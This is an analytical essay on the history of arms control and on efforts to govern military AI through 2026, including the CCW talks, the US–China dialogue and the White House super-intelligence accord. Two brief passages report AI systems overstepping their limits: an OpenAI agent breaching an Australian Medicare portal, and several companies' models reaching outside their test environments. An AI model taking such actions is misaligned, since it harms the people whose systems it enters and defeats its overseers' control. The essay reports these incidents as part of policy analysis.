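Fear of retaliation is the most common explanation for why Germany and the Allies did not wage gas warfare against each other in the Second World War. In May 1942 Churchill warned that Britain would use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Germany had invented nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed, but one of its leading chemists told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. By then Germany was also losing control of the air, so its cities were more exposed than Britain's. The Allies kept gas close to the front so they could retaliate if necessary. In December 1943 a German air raid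 on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying mustard bombs, and the escaping gas killed more than 80 people.

The wars outside Europe support this explanation, since Italy and Japan used gas against opponents who could not retaliate with it, and Japan rarely used it against American troops. But both sides could retaliate in the First World War, and they still gassed each other for three years. Fear of retaliation also did not stop Britain and Germany from bombing each other's cities. And by 1945 Japan had little means of gassing the United States, yet the United States did not use gas against Japanese garrisons.

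Jeffrey Legro, a political scientist, looks instead at the culture of armed forces. Armies train and buy equipment for the way of fighting they believe in, and most officers in the 1930s saw gas as a nuisance. It depended on the weather, contaminated ground their own troops had to cross and slowed an advance. The German army, which relied on speed and on horses that were hard to protect from gas, had particular reason to dislike it. Legro contrasts gas with bombing and submarine warfare, where air forces and navies had built their plans around the methods that governments hoped to restrain.

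British behaviour only partly supports this argument. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany, and they advised against them, partly because they doubted that gas would be decisive. Yet in 1940, when the British were desperate, commanders who disliked gas had still planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on English beaches.

Richard Price, another political scientist, stresses the moral taboo against gas. Soldiers have condemned many new weapons as cruel and then accepted them, but gas kept its bad reputation, which Price traces partly to the Hague declaration of 1899. In June 1943 President Roosevelt said that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed gas, and promised that the United States would never use it first. The denials by Italy and Japan also suggest that governments expected to be blamed for using it.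 Trager similarly thinks that modern bans on chemical and biological weapons reduce the weapons' influence even when some states cheat, because hardly anyone can openly claim to have them.

A taboo cannot explain German restraint, because the Nazi government murdered millions of people with gas in its camps. Fear of retaliation and the army's doubts explain it much better. The taboo did not protect Ethiopians either, whom many Europeans regarded as outside the civilised world. It probably mattered more in the United States, where Roosevelt held to it even against an enemy that could barely retaliate. It also gave all governments a simple line to observe, since any use of gas would have been an obvious change.

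### Morrow's study of compliance

In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), a draft of a book he published in 2014, the political scientist James Morrow looked for wider patterns. He and his assistants examined the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion in 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. They recorded how each country treated each of its enemies in nine areas of the law, including chemical and biological weapons, bombing, prisoners and civilians. French treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case.

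The researchers rated how serious and how frequent the violations were, then combined the ratings into four levels of compliance. Of 947 cases with usable evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low and 6 per cent none. Countries kept the rules on chemical and biological weapons best and those protecting civilians worst. Morrow argues that this is because any armed soldier can kill a civilian, but soldiers can use gas only if their commanders supply it. When soldiers often break a rule on their own, the enemy cannot tell whether their government ordered it, and retaliation can escalate.

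Morrow argues that treaties work by telling each side what to expect. If both countries have ratified a rule, each knows that the other accepts it and will probably answer violations in kind. His results partly support this. The two sides usually behaved alike, with their compliance differing by at most one level in over 90 per cent of cases. When both had ratified the relevant treaty, each side's conduct depended between 28 and 162 per cent more strongly on the other's than in the remaining cases. Joint ratification also made full compliance somewhat more likely, though the effect was modest. A country's own ratification was followed by better conduct only among democracies, a result that also appears in Morrow (2007), *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*

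For gas, bombing, ceasefires and war at sea, where soldiers have less scope to act alone, both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of cases when both had ratified the relevant treaty and 37 per cent when neither had. Bombing may explain part of that gap, because no treaty on it ever took effect, so every bombing case counts as unratified. Governments that ratify a rule may also have already intended to keep it. Morrow accepts this and sees it as one way treaties help, since refusing to ratify warns others what to expect.

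The good record on gas warrants particular caution. Morrow's team counted a country as complying if specialist histories reported no use of gas. This included countries without chemical weapons, because the team assumed they could have made some. Many of these cases may involve governments that never considered using gas. The study also rates conduct over a whole war, so it cannot show how one attack led to another.

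Ethiopia and Iran had each ratified the same treaty as their attacker, a condition Morrow considers important, but neither could retaliate with gas when the attacks began. He found that overall military strength made little difference to compliance across all nine areas. But when one side committed frequent, serious violations while the other still obeyed the rules, the obeying side often had little means of retaliating.

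## Testing the conditions across many agreements

Researchers who study what makes arms control succeed have far fewer cases to compare than the hundreds Morrow had. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War. It finds only two major such agreements on other weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that has since collapsed.

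### Forty-four attempts and five close studies

One way to get more cases is to go further back in time. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, list attempts to limit weapons from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The list has 44 entries, some of which combine several treaties. An attempt counts as a success if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used. Their verdicts fall into five groups:

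| Verdict | Before 1868 | 1868–1945 | Since 1945 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful, or generally so | 2 | 4 | 18 | 24 |
| Partly successful | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Short-lived, or later collapsed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Failed | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Unknown | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Scharre and Lamberth explain the results with two criteria. **Desirability** depends on a weapon's military value relative to its horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, danger to civilians and the risk of setting off a war or an arms race. **Feasibility** depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can obey it in practice, whether others can verify that they do, and how many countries must agree. The criteria build on earlier lists by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both found that states resist giving up effective weapons.

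These criteria fit the history well, partly because they are flexible. American and Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules, which should have counted against them. Scharre and Lamberth reply that only two countries had to agree and that the rules applied in peacetime. That may be right, but with several criteria and no fixed weights, one of them can nearly always explain an exception. The list also doesn't score each attempt on desirability and feasibility, so readers can't use it to test how well those scores predict success.

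Scharre and Lamberth's list records whether each rule was legally binding, which they think has "little to no bearing" on success. They rate 20 of the 34 binding rules with a known outcome as successful. They rate all three informal understandings as successful, including American and Soviet restraint over anti-satellite weapons. But an informal understanding that failed would have left little trace, so it would not have been on the list.

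Some verdicts are generous. The list describes the Biological Weapons Convention as "generally successful, with some exceptions", although one exception was the vast Soviet programme. Other verdicts are out of date. The list rates limits on long-range nuclear weapons as successful, but the last treaty setting such limits expired in February 2026.

Wasil and colleagues studied only five security arrangements for dual-use technologies, but in depth: the IAEA, the START treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their controls on exports of arms and related technology. For each, they described its purpose, its powers, how its members make decisions, and a case of suspected cheating.

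Their first lesson is that verification is essential, but their own account of Iran shows its limits. Iran was already under inspection when an opposition group publicly revealed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA then investigated and found Iran in breach of its obligations. After the 2015 nuclear deal, inspectors reported that Iran was complying, but the United States left the deal anyway in 2018.

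All five arrangements came into being, and each has faced at least one serious accusation of cheating or obstruction. The comparison can therefore suggest how to design an institution, but it can't show why governments create one in some cases and not in others.

### What the statistical studies measured

*The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* (2018), by the political scientist Sarah Kreps, examines how binding governments make their agreements on nuclear security. Governments that fear cheating have a reason to want firm legal commitments, but those commitments also limit what they can do themselves. The dataset Kreps published covers all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, so it can include proposals that failed. It records when states signed the agreements and when they took effect, if they did. These dates show which agreements governments accepted, but not whether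 they kept them.

*The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong, 2021), a doctoral thesis, instead measures how long agreements last. It examines whether they last longer if they have verification, a body to settle disputes, a nuclear-armed member or arrangements for sharing technology. Longevity is easy to measure, but an agreement can last while a member violates it. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for the first seventeen of its more than fifty years.

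In the broadest study, a 2022 review, Steven Hoffman and colleagues examined whether treaties of every kind achieve their aims. Mathieu Poirier, a co-author, told Nautilus that the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

The team converted each result to a z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its uncertainty. This let them compare results as different as trade flows and child labour, though a z-statistic says more about how clear an effect is than about how large it is. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise the findings:

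- Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects.
- Treaties on security, human rights, humanitarian crises, the environment and maritime matters had no measurable benefit on average.
- Outside trade and finance, enforcement (such as financial sanctions or expulsion) was the only design feature linked to better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not.
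- Treaties from larger negotiating forums tended to have weaker effects.
- Studies found larger effects when they measured from signature than from ratification or entry into force.

We can learn very little about arms control from the finding about enforcement, because the review had no security treaty with an enforcement mechanism to compare with those without one. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had such mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties. None of the other 28 did, and these include all the treaties on security, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime matters. Outside trade and finance, the case for enforcement therefore rests on two environmental treaties.

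The review also included only treaties with more than two parties, which excludes SALT I, the INF Treaty and New START, some of the best-documented arms control agreements. The review is a good reason to distrust claims that security treaties usually work, but it is weak evidence that they don't. It could have missed a benefit, especially where a category contains few treaties and researchers struggle to measure what they prevented.

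### Agreements that nobody reached

A researcher who studies only concluded agreements can miss the very condition that made them possible. Suppose governments try to negotiate 40 agreements. In half of the attempts they have a workable way to check compliance, and in the other half they don't. The invented results are:

| | Attempts | Concluded | Concluded and kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workable checking | 20 | 12 | 9 |
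| No workable checking | 20 | 4 | 3 |

Among all attempts, 45 per cent with checking ended in an agreement that held, compared with 15 per cent without it. Checking tripled the chance of success by helping governments reach agreement in the first place. Among concluded agreements alone, checking seems to make no difference, because governments kept 75 per cent both with it (9 of 12) and without it (3 of 4). A study of only signed treaties would therefore not show this effect.

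This is a form of **selection bias**, in which the way researchers choose their cases distorts the result. It affects the work of Wasil and colleagues, who included no failed negotiations. Scharre and Lamberth's list has the same weakness to a lesser degree. It includes only one formal proposal that states never ratified, a ban on submarines, and omits the Baruch Plan, the World Disarmament Conference and the 1923 air warfare rules. One strength of Vaynman and Volpe's study is that it includes episodes that produced no agreement.

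Even a complete list of proposals would leave out most of the least promising ideas, because negotiators usually drop them before they become proposals. The delegates at Washington in 1921, for example, never drafted a ban on military aircraft because they thought it was impossible.

### Treaties that ask for little

A treaty can also have a perfect compliance record because it requires almost nothing. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued this in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They were responding to scholars who had observed that states usually keep their treaties and concluded that penalties matter less than clear rules and help for states that struggle to comply.

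Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states may comply because most treaties require them to do little more than they would have done anyway. They defined a treaty's **depth** as the size of the change it requires. A state gains more by cheating on a deeper treaty while others comply, so they expected deeper treaties to need stronger enforcement. On this view, the good record of treaties without penalties doesn't show that deep treaties could work without them.

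If a country would build 100 missiles without a treaty, a treaty that limits it to 120 changes nothing, even though the country complies fully. If the limit is 50 and the country builds 60, it violates the treaty but has 40 fewer missiles than it would have had. Which treaty looks more successful therefore depends on whether a study measures compliance or the effect on weapons.

Scharre and Lamberth call the Seabed Treaty successful and the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 short-lived. But the Seabed Treaty required armed forces to give up very little, while the Washington treaty of 1922 required three navies to scrap battleships. The Washington treaty therefore probably changed more, despite its worse rating.

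A treaty's depth is hard to know because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Scharre and Lamberth call the Non-Proliferation Treaty a "tremendous success" because only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, when many people had predicted 25 to 30. If that prediction was right, something prevented 16 to 21 countries from getting the bomb. If only twelve countries would otherwise have built one, the number falls to three.

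Depth can also change after states sign. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that many governments joined the mine ban thinking they were giving up weapons they no longer used. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 made mines look more useful, so the same treaty required a larger sacrifice, and Finland and Ukraine were already hinting that year that they might leave. A shallow treaty can therefore still be worth having if states accept a limit before it requires them to give up much. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit required little of the superpowers in 1967 and may have spared them an expensive arms race later.

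### Twelve initiatives marked on five conditions

The history of these initiatives suggests five conditions that might help an agreement. Marking each initiative on all five shows how much the evidence can support. "Yes" always means that the condition favoured agreement:

- **Harm:** the technology had already done damage that the public could see.
- **Limit:** the proposal drew a clear line between what was allowed and what was forbidden.
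- **No blocker:** no opponent was in a position to stop the agreement from taking effect.
- **Gain:** every state the agreement needed stood to get more than it gave up.
- **Checking:** the parties could have detected a serious breach with the means available or proposed.

A question mark shows that a reasonable person could give the opposite answer.

| Initiative | Harm | Limit | No blocker | Gain | Checking | Outcome |
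|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force until 1936 |
| Air warfare rules, 1923 | Yes | No | No | No? | No? | Never adopted |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force; several major breaches |
| World Disarmament Conference, 1932–34 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No agreement |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes? | No agreement |
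| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force; largely kept |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | In force; some breaches |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | Yes? | Yes | Yes | No | In force; large secret breach |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force until 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force; Syria broke it |
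| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Yes | Yes | No | No? | Yes | Not in force |
| Mine ban, 1997 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No? | In force; five parties left |

Eight of the twelve took effect, and the marks for the two groups compare as follows:

| Condition | Met by agreements that took effect | Met by the others |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Limit | 8 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
| No blocker | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
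| Gain | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| Checking | 6 of 8 | 2 of 4 |

Every initiative that failed involved visible harm, and three that took effect did not, so visible harm doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. Someone who looked only at the test ban, the chemical treaty and the mine ban could easily miss this and conclude that public horror produces agreements.

The absence of a blocker separates the two groups perfectly, but this is nearly true by definition, since an agreement that someone could and did stop won't have taken effect. The column is more useful for showing how some treaties survived opposition. France and China rejected the 1963 test ban, and the United States and Russia stayed out of the mine ban, but neither treaty depended on their participation.

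Mutual gain also separates the groups perfectly, and its marks match those for blockers in all twelve rows. This makes sense because a government that expects to lose from an agreement will block it if it can. But because the marks are identical, we can't tell from the table which of the two conditions matters more. Anyone who marks these cases today also knows how they ended, and could easily take the fact that both sides signed as evidence that both gained.

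Several of the marks for mutual gain are debatable. Countries without the bomb may have gained too little from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and countries with dangerous neighbours too little from the mine ban. Conversely, all the powers might have gained from rules that protected their cities from bombers, and India might have gained from a test ban that also bound China. If all four marks changed, mutual gain would be present in 6 of the 8 successes and 2 of the 4 failures, instead of all 8 successes and none of the failures. It would still be more common among the successes, but by a much smaller margin.

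The result for checking is weaker still. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could be marked "No", because inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear plants. The air warfare rules could be marked "Yes", because bomb damage is easy to see, although a deliberate attack on a town could look like bad aim. With those two changes, "Yes" would be more common among the failures (3 of 4) than among the agreements that took effect (5 of 8). But the Baruch Plan's inspectors might have missed hidden uranium mines, and the use of landmines is hard to conceal for long. Changing only those two marks instead would give a "Yes" to 7 of the 8 agreements that took effect and 1 of the 4 failures, which would be strong support. Both sets of changes are defensible, so we can't tell from these cases how much checking matters for reaching an agreement.

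The marks for clear limits depend on what counts as clear. The chemical and biological treaties each ban a whole class of weapons, but whether a substance counts as a weapon depends partly on its owner's purpose. If that test is too vague to count as clear, both treaties lose their "Yes", and the score falls to 6 of 8 against 2 of 4. Governments can also reject a very clear rule, as with the Baruch Plan and the comprehensive test ban.

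Without the four failures, three of the table's five columns would contain only "Yes", and readers could not tell whether those conditions helped.

Whether an agreement held after it took effect is a separate question. The largest breaches were of the Geneva Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention. Poor checking helps to explain the breaches of the convention but not those of the protocol, since investigators confirmed Iraq's gas attacks during the war. Among these twelve, only the Baruch Plan promised automatic punishment, and it never took effect, so a sixth column for penalties would offer almost nothing to compare. Hoffman's review had the same problem.

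## AI before peace and security bodies

Governments have discussed AI in most of the forums that handled earlier weapons, but by December 2026 they had not adopted a binding norm specific to its military use. The ordinary laws of war apply to an army that uses AI, and much of the debate is about whether those laws are enough.

### The Security Council and the General Assembly

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, with Britain in the chair. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, asked for a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that work without human control. China wanted the UN to play a central role in governing AI, while Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing the subject.

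The Council discussed AI again in December 2024 and September 2025. At the 2025 meeting the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. None of the three meetings produced a resolution. The Council could in principle impose limits under Chapter VII, as it did on Iraq, but the United States, China and Russia could each veto them.

The General Assembly has gone further, because no state has a veto there. In November 2023 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. On 29 October 2026 it approved another by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but opposed the 2026 one, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and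 Israel.

In December 2024 the Assembly also adopted a resolution proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea on other military uses of AI. It affirmed that international law applies at every stage of a military system's life, from design to use, and asked governments for their views. Like earlier Assembly resolutions on weapons, it is only a recommendation.

In August 2025 the Assembly created a permanent scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise research on AI without telling governments what to do, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution confines both to non-military uses. The panel may therefore study how criminals could use a model to break into a power network, but not how an army could use it to do the same. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, a binding treaty, also leaves out national defence.

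Leaving out military uses probably made these texts easier to accept, since no government had to discuss its armed forces. But it also prevents arms negotiators from asking the panel to settle a technical dispute. Military AI has no official group like the Geneva experts whose 1958 report helped start the test ban talks.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss such weapons. They met informally from 2014 and set up a formal expert group in 2016. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 they told the group to draft elements of an instrument by the end of 2026, "without prejudging its nature".

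The CCW seems well suited to the task, because governments can add a protocol on a particular weapon, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995. But its 128 parties decide by consensus, and Løvold notes that they adopted their last protocol in 2003.

Before the review conference of November 2026, governments disagreed about how fast to move and towards what:

- Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027.
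- Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol.
- The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that Washington had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

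Russia argued at the conference that existing laws of war cover these weapons, according to the legal news site Jurist. Most participating governments replied that those laws were not designed for automated targeting. A commander, for example, must judge before an attack whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive. That is difficult if the weapon will choose what to hit an hour later, when a bus full of people may have stopped beside the target.

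The number of states that wanted a treaty is hard to establish. The 163 governments that voted for the October resolution asked the CCW to negotiate "an instrument", a word that can also mean a voluntary document. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but Jurist describes the 98 as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one. The count of 98 is the better guide to support for a treaty, though some of those states may be less committed than the title suggests.

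The conference ran a day over and ended on Saturday 21 November. The parties gave the expert group two years to "elaborate an international instrument", but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. They will not decide whether the instrument is binding until the drafting is finished. The decision kept Schialer's timetable but dropped his commitment to a protocol.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward" and said the need for consensus had prevented a stronger one. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. Thöni has a point, because the experts must now write a whole instrument, whereas before they only had to list its elements. But the United States and Russia conceded very little, since in 2028 either country can still insist that the text be voluntary, or block it.

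Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as Canada and its partners did with landmines. If all 98 states belong to the convention, they would have more than the 86 votes that make up two-thirds of its membership. Belgium warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. But the new mandate may delay a break, because it gives governments that want a treaty a reason to wait until 2028.

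### The American and Chinese dialogue

The United States and China have moved faster than the multilateral talks, but their commitments are much vaguer. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, without setting up regular talks. They discussed the subject again in September 2026, during trade consultations (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

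A few days later, Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement, which use different names because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November 2026". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing and managing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

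Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough for the U.S.-China channel or what each side would have to report. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war.

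Chinese commentators noticed the same gap. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that the negotiators had run short of time and left the details for November. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in their November AI dialogue?") calls on the two countries to define what counts as a serious risk and to agree on how quickly to report an incident, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report.

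A government can report only what it knows. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have shortened that delay unless the company had first told Washington. Such a channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

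It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Five days later, Gilad Abiri's article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next"), in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. Abiri argues that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

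### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The most important reported result of the Shenzhen meeting comes from an interview Bessent gave to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

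These are very different rules. If a general ordered an offensive and then sent out a thousand drones that choose their own targets, the second rule would allow it because a human launched the operation. The first would seem to forbid it, since no human took part in the decision to attack each target. Neither version defines "involved," which could mean anything from choosing a target to pressing a button when a computer recommends it.

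China's official account is more general. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), Yang and Wang (2026) report Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. They do not mention military decisions, so their report does not confirm Bessent's account, but it does not contradict it either, because such summaries leave things out. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

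There is better evidence for a narrower promise than for the Shenzhen understanding. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in their own accounts of the meeting. If the Shenzhen understanding also covers conventional weapons, it is much broader. But China has not publicly accepted the broader wording, so other governments would have little basis for holding China to it.

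### An accord with companies

On 29 September, four days after announcing the dialogue with China, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of five technology companies and the president of OpenAI. The other companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train or deploy the most advanced models:

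1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including any risk that they will hack other systems or help make biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

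The accord creates no new legal requirements, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "police yourselves". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were already accepting responsibility.

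The accord specifies who should check what more fully than the agreements between governments do. But it applies to American companies, does not cover autonomous weapons, and leaves each signatory free to stop following it. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, warns that unless commercial incentives change, companies could use the accord as cover for cutting their losses by spending less.

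| Measure | Military uses | Force | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council meetings, 2023–25 | Discussed | None | None |
| General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI | Covered | Recommendations | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Excluded | Advice and discussion | None |
| CCW expert mandate, 2026 | Autonomous weapons only | An instruction to draft | Not yet decided |
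| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Unclear | Political promise | None announced |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Covered, by Bessent's account | Political promise | None announced |
| White House accord, 2026 | Autonomous weapons left out | Voluntary | Internal teams and outside auditors |

### The politics compared with earlier cases

A series of accidents helped put AI safety on the agenda in 2026, much as the Bravo test did for nuclear testing. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had reached outside their test environments, and Basu calls this the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The responses also address this kind of failure. The accord directs companies to stop their models from hacking, and the channel with China is for reporting incidents. But these were the least demanding responses available, and the harm was far less visible than Bravo's.

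The campaign against autonomous weapons has relied less on any one disaster, but it does have public support. Løvold cites a survey in which 94 per cent of British respondents wanted a treaty. The survey was by the polling firm Dynata and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty. The United States and Russia still opposed a mandate.

Washington and Moscow drafted several Cold War treaties together, but both now resist binding rules. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could avoid their vetoes, though it would not bind the armies whose weapons its supporters most want to limit.

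Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons also have little to offer in exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons could at least promise not to build them, but many of the governments asking for this ban are not about to build autonomous weapons that would challenge the United States or Russia. Their bargaining position could improve if cheap autonomous drones spread to more governments and armed groups, because the major powers would then gain from limits on others. By then, however, the major powers' own forces might depend on these weapons.

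The incident channel offers the clearest mutual gain. Both countries would benefit from learning that a strange cyberattack came from an escaped program rather than a deliberate act of war, and neither has to give up a model or a chip to receive that warning. This is probably why they could agree on it so quickly. It is also why the agreement is weak evidence of their willingness to accept limits. In Shenzhen they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

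### Should Washington widen its lead first?

Some people in Washington think the United States should get further ahead in AI before it negotiates limits with China. Mahmood reports that American policymakers, whom he does not name, want to extend a lead of six to twelve months to as much as two years by closing loopholes in chip export controls. China makes only about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States, by his figures, and gets much of what it uses from smuggled or rented American chips. If China expected to fall further behind, it might prefer a deal soon to a worse one later.

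Bessent similarly told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that this competition would not affect the understanding on military decisions. His argument for staying ahead applies whether or not there are negotiations. The week of the summit, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on Chinese customers who rent chips in foreign data centres.

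History offers some support for bargaining from strength. Japan accepted a smaller navy in 1922 partly because it feared an American building programme it could not match. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe but offered to negotiate about them. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles began to arrive in 1983, but in 1987 it agreed to abolish the whole class. The missile case shows that a build-up can create something to trade, but not that a larger lead helps, since the Soviet Union was ahead in those missiles when NATO made its decision.

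Mahmood objects that arms control has worked only between equals, except when the weaker side accepted a disadvantage because it could not win. But the people he criticises are hoping that the weaker side will accept a disadvantage for that reason.

The better objection is that leads are hard to measure and may not last. In 1970 the United States declined to trade away its lead in multiple-warhead missiles. The Soviet Union tested its own version in 1973 and later fitted it to larger missiles, which worried American planners for years. The atomic monopoly also ended far sooner than General Groves had expected. An American government that waits for a two-year lead in AI might miss the period when limits would be most useful, and would have trouble knowing when it had that lead.

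Export controls could also use up the leverage they are meant to create. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If he is right, Washington will be able to bargain with an offer to relax the controls for some time, but that offer will be worth less each year if China catches up sooner.

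A lead also helps negotiations only if the leading country is willing to trade some of it away, as Hughes offered to do with American battleships in 1921. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. If that remains the policy, a two-year lead would not make an agreement any more likely than a six-month lead would.

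## Whether AI can be limited and checked as earlier technologies were

An agreement on AI could limit a use, a capability, a training run or a stock of chips. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and it can use thousands of chips for months. Vaynman and Volpe place AI as a whole in their "dead zone", where civilian and military versions are hard to tell apart and inspections would expose too much. Rating each of the four possible limits separately gives a different result, though the ratings are debatable.

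| Object of the rule | What an inspector would see | What a state would fear revealing | Distinguishability | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A use, such as drones choosing their own targets | A drone that may look the same with or without human control | Targeting software, tactics and weaknesses | Low | High |
| A capability, such as helping to make germ weapons | Test results for the models the developer declares | The models themselves, including secret ones | Low | High |
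| A training run above a set size | Busy chips, power use, data traffic and records | Training data and methods | Medium | High |
| A stock of chips | Chips, buildings and cooling equipment | Total computing power and the location of data centres | High for counting chips, low for judging their purpose | High |

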